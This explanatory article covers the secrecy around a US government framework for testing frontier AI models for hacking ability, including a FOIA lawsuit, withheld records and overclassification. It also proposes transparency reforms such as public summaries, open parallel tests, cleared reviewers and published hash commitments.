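Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they tend to accept an agency's judgment about what would harm national security. The government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case and can end the case. The group Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that courts can't review an action unless they can identify it.

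### An information request for seven pages

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the text of the testing framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the program. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold. On September 1, it sued four agencies and offices, including the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It did not sue the NSA, which has a separate law that protects information about its activities from FOIA requests.

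The government produced 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the result as "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the government declined to produce the key documents on October 30 despite the agreement.

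Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld, a total of 30 records and 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, protection under another law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations |
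| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, protection under another law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but a White House official told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 classification order allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but a senior official must direct each classification, document by document. If the framework was already classified in early August, officials needed a legal basis for going over it with company staff who lacked clearances.

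The government also said it could not release even part of any record. This is hard to believe about the framework, which is seven pages on how to take part in a voluntary program. It presumably includes some details that would not help foreign spies, such as an email address for applications.

The business exemption is easier to defend for the messages to AI labs. The government said it had drawn the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which rivals would like to see. But the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any customers.

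When Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the law behind the framework, the government pointed to the draft order, written three days after Trump canceled the first signing. The government withheld the draft because it included discussions with Justice Department lawyers. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that made its own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like the framework are "textbook public records". Courts have generally agreed that agencies cannot treat a rule they are applying as an internal deliberation, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in this case by November 6.

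The messages on the list concern partners cleared for early access to "a covered model" and begin on June 25, five weeks before officials finished the framework. So the government was deciding who could use at least one model before it had finished its rules.

### Whistleblowers and state laws

An employee of a spy agency who sees serious wrongdoing can report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Together, these steps can take up 21 days of a 30-day review. The process also depends on officials forwarding the complaint. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern.

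Federal law also protects whistleblowers at spy agencies' contractors. But a company that lends its model voluntarily may have no contract, so an engineer there who thinks the NSA is misusing the model might not be covered. An employee who took classified evidence to a newspaper could go to prison.

California and New York can regulate the companies but not the federal testers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

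A California report could therefore reveal that a government test took place, though probably not the results. The law lets companies black out material to protect trade secrets or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The White House has given that much detail about its framework only in response to a lawsuit.

### Do officials classify too much?

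Officials have admitted that the government classifies too much information. In 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, thought three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Both figures are impressions, although Haave had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

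A 2006 audit provides firmer evidence. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system, examined 1,353 records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24 percent clearly should not have been classified and another 12 percent were questionable. Most of the records were old, so the error rate for new test results could be lower.

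The panel that hears final appeals against refusals to declassify has released at least some additional text in roughly seven of ten documents. This shows that agencies' first decisions are often wrong, but not that 70 percent of all secrets are unjustified, because people probably appeal the weakest refusals.

Overclassification happens partly because officials may lose their careers for releasing a harmful secret but rarely face consequences for withholding harmless information. The 2009 order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but the official who decides what to classify may be the one disclosure would embarrass.

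### Keeping the questions and showing the work

The simplest reform would be a public summary with a classified annex, as the five senators requested. For the trillion-parameter model, the summary might say that the NSA tested it for 26 days with its safeguards off, found it above the threshold, and asked the company to fix two problems. The annex would describe the tasks and the problems. The agency would write both parts, so it could put anything awkward in the annex. That would be harder if a reviewer with a security clearance compared the two and signed the summary as fair.

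Officials could also publish an open test with the same number of tasks as the secret one, at similar difficulty but with different targets. If ten models ranked in nearly the same order on both, outsiders could use the open test to check roughly whether the secret one was sensible. If one model did far better on the open test than on the secret one, its developer might have trained it on the open questions, so officials would have to replace them regularly. The open test also could not cover secret facts, such as details of nuclear weapons.

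Cleared independent reviewers could examine the secret test directly. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

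This would catch technical mistakes, but the centers would be independent only of the companies, not of the government, because the Pentagon would choose them and funds much of their work. Congress could make the centers more independent by appointing some reviewers itself and letting them report disagreements to its committees. The extra review would also take up part of a 30-day window that is already short.

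A fixed publication date would help with results that are dangerous only for a while. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The NSA could likewise publish the results of its hacking tests 90 days after a model's release, extending the deadline only for flaws that nobody had fixed. Under the 2009 order, most classified records of lasting historical value become public automatically after 25 years, but no one will be using the model by then. Test questions on nuclear topics might have to stay secret even longer.

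### A fingerprint published in advance

A hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, could show that officials did not change a test after seeing the results. Suppose that on August 1 the NSA puts its 100 hacking tasks, scoring rules, pass mark of 60 and a long random number into one file, then publishes only the file's hash.

In October, the company's model scores 63, and the NSA designates it as covered. The company suspects that officials lowered the mark from 65 to 60 after seeing the score. A cleared reviewer opens the original file, recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match shows that the mark was 60 all along.

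The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If officials published a hash of the pass mark alone, anyone could compute the hashes of all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A random number of 128 bits has this many possible values:

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Nobody could try them all. Officials would keep the number secret until they were ready to open the file.

Separate hashes for each task would let reviewers check a sample without seeing the whole test. If officials had replaced 20 of the 100 tasks, and reviewers opened ten at random, the chance of finding at least one replacement would be:

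1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91) ≈ 90 percent

The method costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, but it proves only that the file is unchanged. The tasks could still be badly designed, or the testers could score the answers wrongly. Officials could also cheat by publishing hashes of several files with different pass marks and later revealing whichever one suited them. To prevent this, they would have to publish a single hash for each version of the test, in a register that also showed when that version took effect.

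### What happened with software flaws

Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, after years of criticism. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already forced the release of an earlier, redacted version.

The charter names the agencies on the review board, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the agencies cannot agree, they vote. At least once a year, the board must reconsider each flaw it has kept secret. Publishing the charter revealed no flaws, so officials could probably publish the AI testing procedure just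 as safely.

The process has a mixed record. In 2015, the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. But the number of flaws matters less than how dangerous they are and how long the agency keeps them secret. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the stolen code in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations that had not installed the patch.

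Congress later required annual reports with an unclassified section. The first one made public showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had decided on in earlier years. It did not give the number of flaws the government kept, so the public cannot tell what share was disclosed. The government would have kept about four flaws if the 39 were 91 percent of the total, and 39 if they were half.

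Critics also object that agreements with outside parties can keep a flaw out of the review process. In 2016, the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an attacker's iPhone and said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The AI framework might create a similar gap because Trump's June order calls for nondisclosure rules when companies lend their models. An agency could argue that reporting a flaw found with a borrowed model would reveal what the model can do.

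AI could also overwhelm the board. A process that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle with a model like Mythos Preview, whose users found more than 10,000 serious ones in about two months. The White House launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE in July 2026 to coordinate fixing flaws, but did not name the participants or publish the terms. Protect Democracy also asked for those terms, but according to Bot Mutiny, none of the records on the government's list matches that request.

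A charter for AI testing could copy the published membership and criteria of the software process and avoid its main gap. The NSA could report each year how many models it tested, how many it designated, how many flaws it found, and how many of those flaws it had not yet reported to the software's makers. An inspector general could check the totals against the classified files.
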